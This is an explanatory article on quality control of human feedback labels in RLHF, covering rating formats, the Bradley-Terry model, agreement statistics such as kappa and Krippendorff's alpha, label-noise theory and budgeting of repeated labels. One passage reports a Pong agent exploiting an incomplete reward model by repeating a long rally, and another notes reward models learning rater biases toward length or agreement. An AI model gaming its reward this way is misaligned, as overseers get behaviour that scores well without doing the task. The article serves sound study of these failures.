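# Quality control of human feedback labels in RLHF: interfaces, rater agreement and noisy binary judgments

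## How a human judgment becomes a reward, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system (the policy) tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each result, and shifts towards the actions that received higher rewards. In RLHF, raters judge samples of the policy's behaviour, and each recorded judgment is a label. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the labels, and the policy then trains with the reward model's score as its reward.

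Researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of several stages in training current language models, alongside training on written examples and on problems whose answers a program can check. Much of the practice is hard to see from outside. According to Lambert, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

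### Why learn a reward at all

For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express success as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a policy can satisfy a simple formula without scrambling the egg properly. Everyday requests are no easier to specify. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, considers the request to set a cup down near someone. People can phrase and fulfil this request in many ways, the colour of the cup is irrelevant, and "near" has no fixed meaning.

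Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function may not exist where quality is a matter of taste. This complicates quality control because there may also be no correct answers to check raters against.

A person could in principle reward the policy directly, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, Christiano and colleagues needed human judgments on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. But each label helps set the reward for a great deal of behaviour that no person sees, so a bad label has wider effects than it would in an ordinary survey.

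### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on an assumption from the statistics of ranking, the Bradley-Terry model. Every item has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers item A to item B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater picks A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the gap. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

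Those 27 labels are expected under the model, even though they look like mistakes to anyone who holds that A is better. A reward model that captured the raters perfectly would still disagree with 27% of the labels on such pairs. The minority labels also carry information about the size of the gap. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, and the 73–27 split yields a gap of 1 rather than 3. If every rater chose A every time, the best-fitting gap would have no upper limit. A project that treats every disagreement between a rater and the reward model as rater error will therefore throw out many sound labels, most of them on close pairs.

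The formula underestimates rater error when the gap is large, because its predicted error rate falls toward zero as the gap widens. At a gap of 10, a rater should pick the worse item less than once in 20,000 tries, but people misclick more often than that. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because human error does not fall to zero on easy cases. This caps the predicted probability of choosing the better item at 95%, however large the gap.

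### What each label format asks of the rater

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two items and says which is better. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to answer. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote each way, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. Some projects also ask raters how much better the winner is. Lambert describes an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no midpoint for ties. For training, the project kept only which side won and discarded the strength of the preference.

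With a rating scale, the rater scores each item on its own, say from 1 to 5. The rater has to apply the same standard throughout, so that a 3 given in the first hour means the same as a 3 given in the fourth. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the simulated robots, though they report this more as working experience than as a measured result.

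A pass/fail label also concerns a single item, but the rater only decides whether it meets a stated criterion, such as whether the agent did what the person asked. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is a looser version that leaves the criterion to the user. The rater has to judge both what happened and what counts as a pass. For a borderline item, the label can depend on where the rater sets the threshold.

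The least familiar format is marks on video, where the rater goes through a recorded episode and clicks the moments at which the agent made progress or a mistake. Abramson and colleagues chose marks because their recordings were hard to compare, since each had its own room, conversation and tasks. The rater is not told where to look, and must notice each event, decide whether it deserves a mark, choose the moment to mark, and label it as progress or a mistake.

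Marks are also sparse. The raters in that study left an average of 14 marks per five-minute episode, so on average at least 286 of an episode's 300 one-second slices are blank. A blank slice could mean that nothing happened, that the rater saw something but thought it too small to mark, or that the rater was skimming. The other formats require an answer for every item on the screen, so an oversight there at least produces a label that someone can check.

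### Slips, biases and differences of opinion

A rater who means to click the positive button but hits the negative one has made a random error, unrelated to the content of the video. Other labels will tend to outvote it. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their slips are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With five raters, it is right about 94% of the time.

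Systematic error recurs for the same kind of item, and adding raters does not help if they share it. Lambert's examples include preferences for answers that are longer, flatter or agree with the user, or have an appealing opening. If a hundred raters all mistake length for quality, their majority vote will very consistently favour long answers, and the reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

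Raters can also genuinely disagree without either making a mistake. In the cup example, one careful rater may take "near" to mean within arm's reach, while another accepts the same side of the room. If the agent sets the cup down two metres away, they will give opposite labels. Adding raters would measure the split more precisely but not remove it, and a majority vote would record one reading of "near" as the truth.

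A three-to-two split looks the same in the data whichever of these caused it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add another cause that is easily mistaken for disagreement, which is that a rater with no opinion answers because the form requires it. Survey researchers have known about such answers since the 1960s. They behave like random error if they scatter, but become systematic if the rater defaults to whichever option came first.

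### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable if the same rater would give it again next week, or if another rater with the same instructions would also give it. It is valid if it captures what it was meant to measure. Agreement statistics, the usual tool for quality control, are direct evidence only of reliability.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. A rater who always takes it to mean informative will pass any test of consistency, but if the project was meant to measure emotional support, the labels will consistently measure the wrong thing. A better question can fix that problem, whereas a real difference in values requires a decision about whose values count.

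Raters can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose five raters watch an agent whose task is to put an orange duck on a shelf. The duck has fallen behind the shelf, but from the camera's angle it seems to rest on top, so all five record a success. A sixth rater watching the same view would only add confidence to the false label. Detecting the error would require information the raters don't have, such as the simulator's record of the duck's position.

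Labels that are individually unreliable can also be valid in aggregate, provided the errors don't consistently favor one answer. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, pooling works this way when raters share an understanding of the question, hold stable views on it, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions, but they expect trouble with contested questions of value.

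### One mark, from screen to reward

Metz and colleagues treat feedback as a measurement whose result depends on the states of the person, the interface and the learning system. All three affect each mark in the DeepMind study, in which people gave instructions to an agent in a simulated house and raters later reviewed the recordings.

Errors can first enter through what the rater sees. Here, raters watched a replay from the agent's own viewpoint, with the dialogue alongside, so they couldn't see anything behind the agent. Clip length can also reduce label quality. In the Atari game Q*bert, the agent that Christiano and colleagues trained on human labels never got past the first level, and they suspect that the short clips were too confusing to judge.

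The wording of the question put to raters also affects the labels. Abramson and colleagues asked for a positive mark when the agent completed the instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative one for a clear mistake or an irrelevant action. In their written example, the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, and wandering into another room counted as negative. But an agent may have to cross another room to reach the bedroom, so two attentive raters could mark that walk differently. Good wording can make the labels more useful. When Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot stood upright, the robot learned better from the human labels than from automatic labels computed from the task's true reward. This result is only suggestive, because the human labels were tested in a single training run.

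Label quality also depends on who the raters are and how many label each item. Tired or inexperienced raters make more mistakes, and in the DeepMind data most episodes had only one rater (the average was 1.2), so there was usually no one to outvote them. When several people label the same item, a majority vote removes minority opinions along with mistakes, while keeping every answer preserves both. Christiano and colleagues pooled labels from different contractors on their Atari games and found that human labels often did only about as well as 40% fewer automatic ones. They list inconsistency between contractors as one possible cause, along with rater error and the uneven rate of labeling.

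The last step is the loss function, which uses the marks to train the reward model. It compares the model's scores for two moments in the same episode. Training pushes the later score above the earlier one if only positive marks lie between them, and below it if only negative marks do. The loss ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them. If there are no marks between the two moments, training pulls their scores together. The policy's reward at each step is the change in score.

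Under this rule, a missed mark changes how pairs are labelled. Suppose the agent picks up the duck at 0:40, drops it at 0:55 and shelves it at 1:20, and the rater overlooks the drop. The pair 0:50 and 1:00 should have trained the score to fall, but now trains it to stay level. The rule would have excluded the pair 0:30 and 1:10 because it spans both a positive and a negative mark, but now counts it as progress, although the duck is back on the floor. The missed click changes every pair that spans it and no other negative mark, always in the agent's favour.

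Training then pushes the policy toward whatever behavior the reward model scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they fitted the reward model only to labels from the start of training. The model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same long rally over and over.

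## What agreement statistics measure and how they mislead

A project can check its raters without knowing the right answers by giving the same items to two or more people and counting how often their labels match. The resulting score depends on how careful the raters were, how many answers they could choose from, how common each answer was, and which formula the project used. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) surveys the formulas for researchers who label text, and most of the same issues arise with human feedback.

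### Raw agreement and the majority label

Raw agreement between two raters is the number of items they labelled the same way divided by the number they both labelled. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1. They match on six, so their raw agreement is 60%.

Three or more raters will split on some items. The statistician Joseph Fleiss handled this in 1971 by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If two raters pass an item and one fails it, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. Raw agreement is the average score over all items.

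Some projects instead report how often a rater agrees with the majority label. This gives higher figures because each rater's own vote helps form the majority. If three raters label by tossing coins, any two will agree half the time, but each will agree with the majority three-quarters of the time. If three raters give pass/fail labels and the average pair agrees on 73% of items, the average rater agrees with the majority on 86.5%, while all three agree on only 59.5%. Comparing each rater with the majority of the other raters keeps the rater's own vote out of the comparison.

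Raw agreement rates from tasks with different numbers of options aren't comparable either. Two raters who pick at random between A and B agree half the time. With a third option, such as a tie, they agree a third of the time. So 70% agreement is 20 points above guessing in a two-option task and almost 37 points above it in a three-option task.

How a project treats ties can move the figure further. Say two raters compare 100 pairs of clips. They pick the same winner on 60, both call a tie on 6, pick opposite winners on 10, and on the other 24 only one of them calls a tie. Their raw agreement is 66%. If the project drops every pair that either rater called a tie, agreement rises to 86% (60 out of 70) without any label changing.

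### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected statistics compare the agreement that raters reached with the agreement they would reach by drawing labels at random. Writing Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance, the usual form is:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement below chance. The main statistics differ in how they estimate Ae.

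Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both labelled every item, and it estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each label. Meg answered 1 on 20% of the items and Owen on 40%. By chance, both would answer 1 on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of items and both would answer 0 on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so chance agreement (Ae) is 0.56. They agreed on 60% of items, only slightly more than expected by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.09.

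Fleiss' kappa works for any number of raters, as long as every item has the same number of labels. Different people can label different items, because the calculation pools all the labels to estimate chance agreement, regardless of who gave them. Six of Meg and Owen's 20 labels are 1s, so Ae is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 and kappa is about 0.05. Artstein and Poesio point out that Fleiss' kappa generalises an older statistic, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa, and that the name has caused much confusion. A paper that reports only "kappa" may mean Fleiss' or Cohen's.

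Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. Its formula uses disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

The observed disagreement, Do, is 0.40 for Meg and Owen. The expected disagreement, De, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool differ. With fourteen 0s and six 1s, this is (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19) = 0.442, which gives an alpha of 0.095. For unordered answers, alpha and Fleiss' kappa become almost identical as the number of items grows.

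| Statistic | Data it suits | Basis for chance agreement | Meg and Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any items with at least two labels | None | 0.600 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, both labelling every item | Each rater's own label frequencies | 0.091 |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number of labels on every item | All labels pooled | 0.048 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps | All labels pooled, with a small-sample correction | 0.095 |

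In another of Krippendorff's examples, four raters label twelve items and leave 7 of the 48 labels blank. One item has only one label, which is excluded because there is no other label to compare it with. The remaining 40 labels give an alpha of 0.743. Most of the DeepMind recordings had only one rater each, so they would be excluded too.

Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others. The value of 0.743 comes from weighting every mismatch equally. If the labels are treated as points on a numerical scale, 2 against 3 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 4. The same data then give 0.849, because most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values. A project with an eight-point preference scale therefore has to report which version of alpha it used.

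The choice between Cohen's kappa and pooled statistics such as Fleiss' kappa and alpha matters most when one rater is stricter than another. Cohen's kappa takes each rater's leniency into account when estimating chance agreement, so it discounts some of the disagreement caused by differences in leniency. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled statistics when a project double-labels a small sample to estimate the reliability of a larger set in which each item has one label. A strict rater's labels in the larger set go straight into the training data, so the agreement figure should count strictness as a source of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio add that the statistics usually differ little in practice.

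### Why kappa falls when one answer is rare

If 95% of items belong to one category, two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. Two raters who reach 90% agreement on such data have done slightly worse than chance, and their kappa is about −0.05. This is the prevalence problem, in which chance agreement rises as one answer becomes more common and leaves raters less room to exceed it.

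Kappa can differ widely between equally accurate raters, depending on what share of the items deserve a pass. Suppose two raters each judge 90% of items correctly and make independent mistakes. If half the items deserve a pass, the raters agree on 82% of them all and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% deserve a pass, they still agree on 82%, but kappa drops to 0.25.

The low value reflects a real weakness, although some researchers call it a paradox. Out of 1,000 items in the second case, each rater correctly passes 45 of the 50 good ones and wrongly passes 95 of the 950 bad ones. About two-thirds of each rater's passes are therefore wrong, and a reward model trained on these passes would learn mostly from false successes. Artstein and Poesio defend chance correction on similar grounds. When one answer dominates, a rater who gives it without looking at the item will be right most of the time, so agreement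 on the rare answer is the real test.

Splitting the figure by answer shows the weakness. In this example, when one rater passes an item, the other also passes it only 36% of the time, compared with 90% for fails. *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG*, in which three observers marked seizures in recordings of newborns' brain activity, reported separate rates for seizure and non-seizure alongside kappa, partly because kappa is sensitive to prevalence.

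The same problem occurred in *Suckling and allosuckling behavior of dairy calves in indoor dam-rearing systems*, where three people recorded events from video and all agreed on 85% of them, yet kappa was only 0.21. The researchers had excluded events shorter than 16 seconds because that cut-off gave the highest kappa. With the shorter events included, kappa was 0.13. Choosing a cut-off using the same data from which kappa is reported tends to make kappa too high.

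### What counts as a good value

Many papers describe kappa values with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values up to 0.2 are called slight agreement, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and above 0.8 almost perfect. These cut-offs are conventions with no mathematical basis. On this scale, the two 90%-accurate raters above have substantial agreement when passes are common but only fair agreement when passes are rare.

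Krippendorff's stricter convention treats values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough only for tentative conclusions. He later described even 0.8 as a pretty low standard. The choice of scale can change how a dataset is judged. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 for video preferences substantial, but on Krippendorff's scale that value only just reaches the tentative range, and the bottom of its 95% confidence interval (0.65) falls below it. Authors also don't always use a scale's labels consistently. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) cites Landis and Koch but calls a value of about 0.1 poor, although their scale labels it "slight".

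A test showing that kappa is significantly above zero adds little, because agreement better than chance is too low a standard for raters. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows how far from perfect the agreement could plausibly be.

No agreement threshold can guarantee good training data. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which the kind of error mattered more than the amount of agreement. Learning algorithms generalised well from very noisy labels when the disagreements had no learnable pattern, but struggled with highly reproducible labels when the disagreements had one.

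### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, agreement between two raters reveals how accurate they are. Let a pass/fail question have a right answer, and let each rater be right with probability p on every item, whether the true answer is pass or fail. Their errors must also be independent, so that a mistake by one rater doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. The two labels match if both raters are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)², because there is only one wrong answer to give:

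agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For 73% agreement, the square root is √0.46, or about 0.68, so p is about 84%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because a mistake by either rater alone makes them disagree. Agreement of 60% implies about 72% accuracy, and 90% implies about 95%. The equation also has a second solution, which for 73% agreement is 16% accuracy. It describes raters who are usually wrong, perhaps because they mixed up the two buttons, and agreement alone can't rule it out.

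Two raters can disagree about a preference without either making a mistake. Under a Bradley-Terry model, if response A scores 1 point higher than response B, 73% of labels favour A, so two independent raters agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

The 84% estimate is also too high if some items are harder than others. If both raters are always right on 46% of the items and each guesses at random on the other 54%, they still agree on 46% + 27% = 73% of items, but each rater's accuracy is only 73%.

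Agreement is more misleading when raters make the same errors. Suppose the camera angle fools both raters in a fifth of the episodes, as it did with the duck that had fallen behind the shelf. They agree on all of those episodes and are always wrong. To reach 73% agreement overall, they need to agree on only 66% of the remaining episodes, which implies an accuracy of about 79% on those. Their accuracy across all the episodes is then 63%.

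Without assumptions about errors, 73% agreement between two raters is consistent with an average accuracy anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5%. On the 27% of items where they differ, exactly one of them is right, which adds 13.5 points to their average accuracy. On the 73% where they agree, they could be right every time or wrong every time, which adds between 0 and 73 points. The formula's 84% is close to the top of the possible range.

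Projects can themselves create shared errors. Raters who discuss difficult items will settle on common rules and agree more often, whether or not the rules are right. Krippendorff therefore requires raters in a reliability test to work independently, from written instructions fixed in advance. Before the main labelling, Cheng and colleagues had their five raters label batches of 200 pairs and discuss the conflicts until agreement stabilised. This is sensible training, but the resulting kappa measures agreement among those five people after their discussions. New raters with only the written instructions might agree less.

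### Marks on video, cut into seconds

The formulas so far need a list of items that both raters labelled. Marks on video have no such list, because each rater chooses which moments to mark. One solution is to cut the recording into short intervals and treat each interval as an item. *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency*, a study of behavioural assessment, split two-minute trials into 10-second intervals, and its observers agreed on an average of 93% of them. This figure includes intervals in which neither observer recorded the behaviour.

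When marks are sparse, most of the raw agreement comes from bins that both raters left blank. For example, suppose two raters each place 14 marks, the average in the DeepMind study, in a five-minute episode divided into 300 one-second bins. If seven of each rater's marks fall in the same bins as the other's, the raters disagree on 14 bins and agree on 286, including 279 that both left blank. Raw agreement is then 95.3%.

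By chance, both raters would mark a bin with probability (14/300)² and both would leave it blank with probability (286/300)². Chance agreement is therefore 0.911, and kappa is (0.953 − 0.911) / (1 − 0.911), or about 0.48. When marks are this rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's marks that the other rater also made, which is half here.

Now suppose the second rater notices the same events as the first but clicks one second later each time. If none of the late clicks lands on another mark, the raters have no marked bins in common and disagree on 28 bins. Raw agreement is still 90.7%, but kappa falls to about −0.05, below the level for random clicking, even though both raters saw the same events.

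| What the second rater did | Bins that both raters marked | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed 14 marks, half in the first rater's bins | 7 | 95.3% | 0.48 |
| Marked all 14 events one second late | 0 | 90.7% | −0.05 |
| Left the whole episode blank | 0 | 95.3% | 0.00 |

Raw agreement is the same for a rater who marked nothing as for one who found half the marks, and it is lower for a rater who found them all but marked them late. Kappa is higher for the rater who found half than for the one who marked nothing, but it is still lowest for the late rater.

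Wider bins reduce the effect of small delays, but two clicks a fraction of a second apart can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary. A 10-second bin may also contain both a pickup and a drop, which a simple marked-or-blank label would merge.

### Matching marks instead of seconds

The alternative is to compare only the marks, not the blank seconds. A tolerance window sets how far apart two marks can be and still count as the same event. *Does proper flossing performance translate into effective plaque removal?*, a study of people flossing on video, allowed two seconds for events without a duration. With that window, the rater who clicked one second late matches all 14 marks.

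The window needs a limit because a wide one will match unrelated clicks. Fourteen marks with two seconds on either side cover up to 56 of the 300 seconds, so a random click has up to a 19% chance of landing near one. With five seconds on either side, the chance rises to as much as 47%. A project can estimate its own rate of chance matches by shifting one rater's marks along the recording by a random amount, matching again, and repeating this many times. Reporting agreement for several windows also helps. If agreement rises steeply as the window widens, the raters mostly saw the same events and differed in their timing. *Support System for the Assessment and Intervention During the Manual Material Handling*, a study of workplace lifting, calculated agreement at tolerances from half a second to two seconds.

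Each mark should also match at most one other mark. Otherwise, a rater who clicks five times around one event could get five matches. The matching method should maximize the number of pairs, because taking the closest pair first can miss some. Suppose one rater marks seconds 40 and 43, the other marks 42 and 45, and the window is two seconds. The closest pair is 43 and 42, but matching them leaves only 40 and 45, which are too far apart to match. Matching 40 with 42 and 43 with 45 finds both events.

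Precision is the share of a rater's marks that match a reference mark, and recall is the share of reference marks that the rater found. A cautious rater who places five marks, all of which match marks in a reference set of 14, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 36%. A rater who places 40 marks and finds 13 of the 14 has a precision of 33% and a recall of 93%.

These raters need different corrections, and their errors affect the reward model differently. A missed mark hides a change, as with the dropped duck, while a false positive mark can train the model to reward progress that didn't happen. The F1 score, a common summary, obscures this difference. It is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of marks in both sets, which is 53% for the cautious rater and 48% for the other. When neither rater is the reference, one rater's precision is the other's recall, and F1 gives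 a single figure for the pair.

Comparing two raters' totals doesn't show whether they marked the same events. Both could mark 14 events without marking any of the same ones. In *The preschool classroom linguistic environment*, a study of children's interactions, the observers' total durations for each category agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation above 0.97. But when the researchers aligned individual events, kappa averaged only 0.66 for interactions with adults and 0.53 for those with other children.

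Once the marks are matched, the project can check how often raters gave matched marks the same sign, positive or negative. Matching has to ignore sign, because otherwise every matched pair would automatically agree. Checking sign separately distinguishes whether raters noticed the same moment from whether they judged it the same way. Two raters who mark the same moment with opposite signs have both paid attention and probably read the instructions differently.

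Chance correction matters here too, because most marks may have the same sign. If both raters call 10 of 12 matched moments positive, both call one negative, and they disagree on the last, they agree on 92% of signs but kappa is only 0.63. With so few negative marks, changing a single click would change kappa a lot. A project therefore needs to pool matched marks from many episodes before relying on it.

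## What theory says about wrong labels and careless raters

Agreement statistics estimate how often raters differ, but the harm wrong labels do to a reward model also depends on which items are mislabeled. In the simplest case, raters reverse labels at random, at the same rate on every item.

### Random flips

Let p be the probability that a careful rater prefers A to B, and let ε be the share of labels that then come out reversed. A recorded vote for A is either a vote for A that stayed as it was, with probability (1 − ε)p, or a vote for B that flipped, with probability ε(1 − p). The recorded share for A is therefore:

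q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If each label is flipped with probability ε, every preference's distance from an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.2 the factor is 0.6, so a 73% preference shows up as 64%. When ε is below 0.5, the preferred item keeps its majority, and stronger preferences still look stronger than weaker ones. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that the majorities reverse.

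The Bradley-Terry scores shrink too, but unevenly.

| True score gap | Careful raters preferring the better item | Recorded share at ε = 0.2 | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 77.2% | 1.22 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80.0% | 1.39 |

No gap can come out above 1.39, because the recorded share never passes 80%. Uneven shrinkage can also misplace items that raters never compared directly. Suppose A is 3 points better than C, and B is 2.4 points better than C. Raters compared A with C directly, but they compared B and C only through D, which lies halfway between them. A's fitted lead over C is 1.22. The 1.2-point gaps between B and D and between D and C each shrink to 0.67, so B's fitted lead over C is 1.34, which wrongly ranks B above A. Building the flip rate into the model avoids this error. Christiano and colleagues do so by allowing for 10% random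 answers, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% because half of all random answers are right.

Flips also raise the number of labels a project needs. A project can tell which item of a close pair people prefer only if the recorded share differs from 50% by more than the sampling error. Flips multiply that difference by (1 − 2ε), while the sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the project needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many. That is 1.6 times at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, 6.3 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. The increase is larger for clear pairs. If 95% of careful raters prefer A, then at ε = 0.2 estimating that share equally well takes about ten times as many labels, because clean labels on such a pair hardly vary.

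A project that knows ε can recover p by subtracting ε from q and dividing by (1 − 2ε), but the division also magnifies the sampling error, so knowing ε doesn't restore the lost information. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) points out the same weakness in a published method that corrects the training loss using weights, which become unstably large as rater accuracy approaches 50%.

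### Errors that more labels do not remove

Collecting more labels does not remove systematic error. If A is better than B by 1 point, but raters' shared preference for length adds 1.5 points to B, 38% of labels will favor A instead of the correct 73%. The estimate will typically land within 5 percentage points of 38% with 100 labels, and within half a percentage point with 10,000.

Errors can also depend on the item without all pointing the same way. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write ρ(x) for the probability that the label on item x is wrong. They show that the expected training loss on x splits into two parts:

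(1 − ρ(x)) × loss against the right label + ρ(x) × loss against wrong labels

When ρ(x), the probability that a rater mislabels item x, exceeds one half on a pass/fail label, the wrong answer gets more weight and training pulls the score towards it. This can happen even when the average error rate is well below one half. If raters mislabel 10% of the time on nine-tenths of the items and 60% of the time on the hardest tenth, the average is 15%. A uniform 15% error rate would not change the order of the items, but here most labels on the hardest tenth are wrong, and adding raters does not fix this.

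Error rates below one half can also do harm if they vary between episodes. Suppose careful raters would pass episode X 90% of the time and episode Y 75% of the time. X is dark and hard to follow, so the actual raters reverse 35% of its labels, compared with 5% for Y. The recorded pass rates are then 62% for X and 72.5% for Y, so the better episode looks worse.

Pan and colleagues argue that preference data has this kind of noise, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and that most existing corrections wrongly assume a uniform rate. Their estimates for public datasets range from about 1% to 48%. But their definition of ρ assumes that every item has a true label, so a difference of opinion on a contested item counts as an error.

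One remedy is to leave out labels that conflict with the labels on similar items. The method represents each item as a vector, compares each label with the reward model's predictions on nearby items, and trains only on a chosen fraction of the data, the part with the most consistent labels. The accompanying proof bounds the error on the items the method keeps but not on the rest, which may include rare cases that the raters got right. If raters make the same mistake on all items of a kind, their labels will be consistent and the method will keep them.

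### Three raters per item, or three times as many items

With a fixed budget, a project can collect three labels on each item and take the majority, or collect one label each on three times as many items. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. That gain in accuracy may not justify labeling only a third as many items.

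By the formula above, a label with flip rate ε is worth about (1 − 2ε)² of a clean label. One label at 80% accuracy is worth 0.36, so three of them on separate items are worth 1.08. If all three are on the same item, their majority vote has a flip rate of 10.4% and is worth 0.63. Labelling separate items therefore yields about 1.7 times as much information. The ratio changes with accuracy, but the majority vote never yields more, because by this measure it is worth at most 2.25 single labels and requires three.

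That calculation assumes that a new item takes no effort to produce and is as useful as the last one. If producing an item takes c times as much effort as labelling it, three labels per item become the better choice once c exceeds about 1.7. A video project should repeat the calculation with its own figures, because a person may have to spend five minutes with the agent to produce a five-minute episode. If labelling the episode takes about as long, c is about 1 and single labels are still better, but not by much.

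Extra items also become less useful as a dataset grows. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced high-quality labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents, and compared ways of spending a budget on five two-answer classification tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best at budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024. Weak labels differ from majority votes, but the result suggests that the simple calculation may not hold for very large datasets.

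Khetan and colleagues prove that labelling many items once beats labelling fewer items several times when rater quality is above a threshold. One label per image also worked better in their image classification experiments, with both simulated and real raters, when unlabelled images cost almost nothing. The proof assumes that some function of the image always gives the right answer, which is more plausible for image classification than for preferences between two essays.

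Using the same number of raters for every item is rarely the best way to repeat labels. If two raters agree, a third can't change the majority. At 80% accuracy two raters agree 68% of the time, so adding a third only after a disagreement takes an average of 2.32 labels per item and gives the same majority labels as always using three. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated a more general rule, which stops collecting labels on an item once the estimated confidence is high enough. With this rule, 15,000 labels covered roughly 23% to 50% more items. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) estimates both rater quality and item difficulty to choose where to collect more labels.

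Repeated labels are clearly the better choice for an evaluation set. A perfect reward model would score 80% against single labels that are right 80% of the time. A model that is right on 90% of items, with mistakes unrelated to the raters', would score 74%. Adding items makes these scores more precise but doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the raters. Repeated labels also make sense when items are scarce, as with a robot's few recorded failures.

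To measure its raters, a project also needs more than one label on some items, but a small share is enough. Giving three labels to a random tenth of the items and one to the rest takes 20% more labels than labeling every item once. The project should also assign items to raters at random. If one person labels all the kitchen episodes, the project can't distinguish that person's habits from features of those episodes.

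### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If raters label enough of the same items, a project can estimate each rater's accuracy without reference labels. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the standard method dates to 1979, when Dawid and Skene wanted to work out patients' true answers from conflicting records. The method alternates between estimating the right answers from the raters' accuracy and estimating the raters' accuracy from those answers.

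Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each mark ten episodes as pass or fail. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that passes and fails are equally common and that each rater is as accurate on passes as on fails.

1. Take the majority label as the truth. Ana matches it on nine episodes, and Ben and Cleo on eight each, so their starting accuracies are 90%, 80% and 80%.
2. Weigh the labels by accuracy. Ana's label counts at odds of 9 to 1, and Ben's and Cleo's at 4 to 1 each. On the episode where Ben and Cleo outvote Ana, the odds are 16 to 9 in their favour, so the majority label is right with probability 64%.
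3. Recount each rater's score, using these probabilities as fractions of a correct answer. Ana gets 5 × 0.993 for the unanimous episodes, 0.36 for the one on which she dissented, and 4 × 0.90 for the rest. Her accuracy becomes 89%, and Ben's and Cleo's become 76%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

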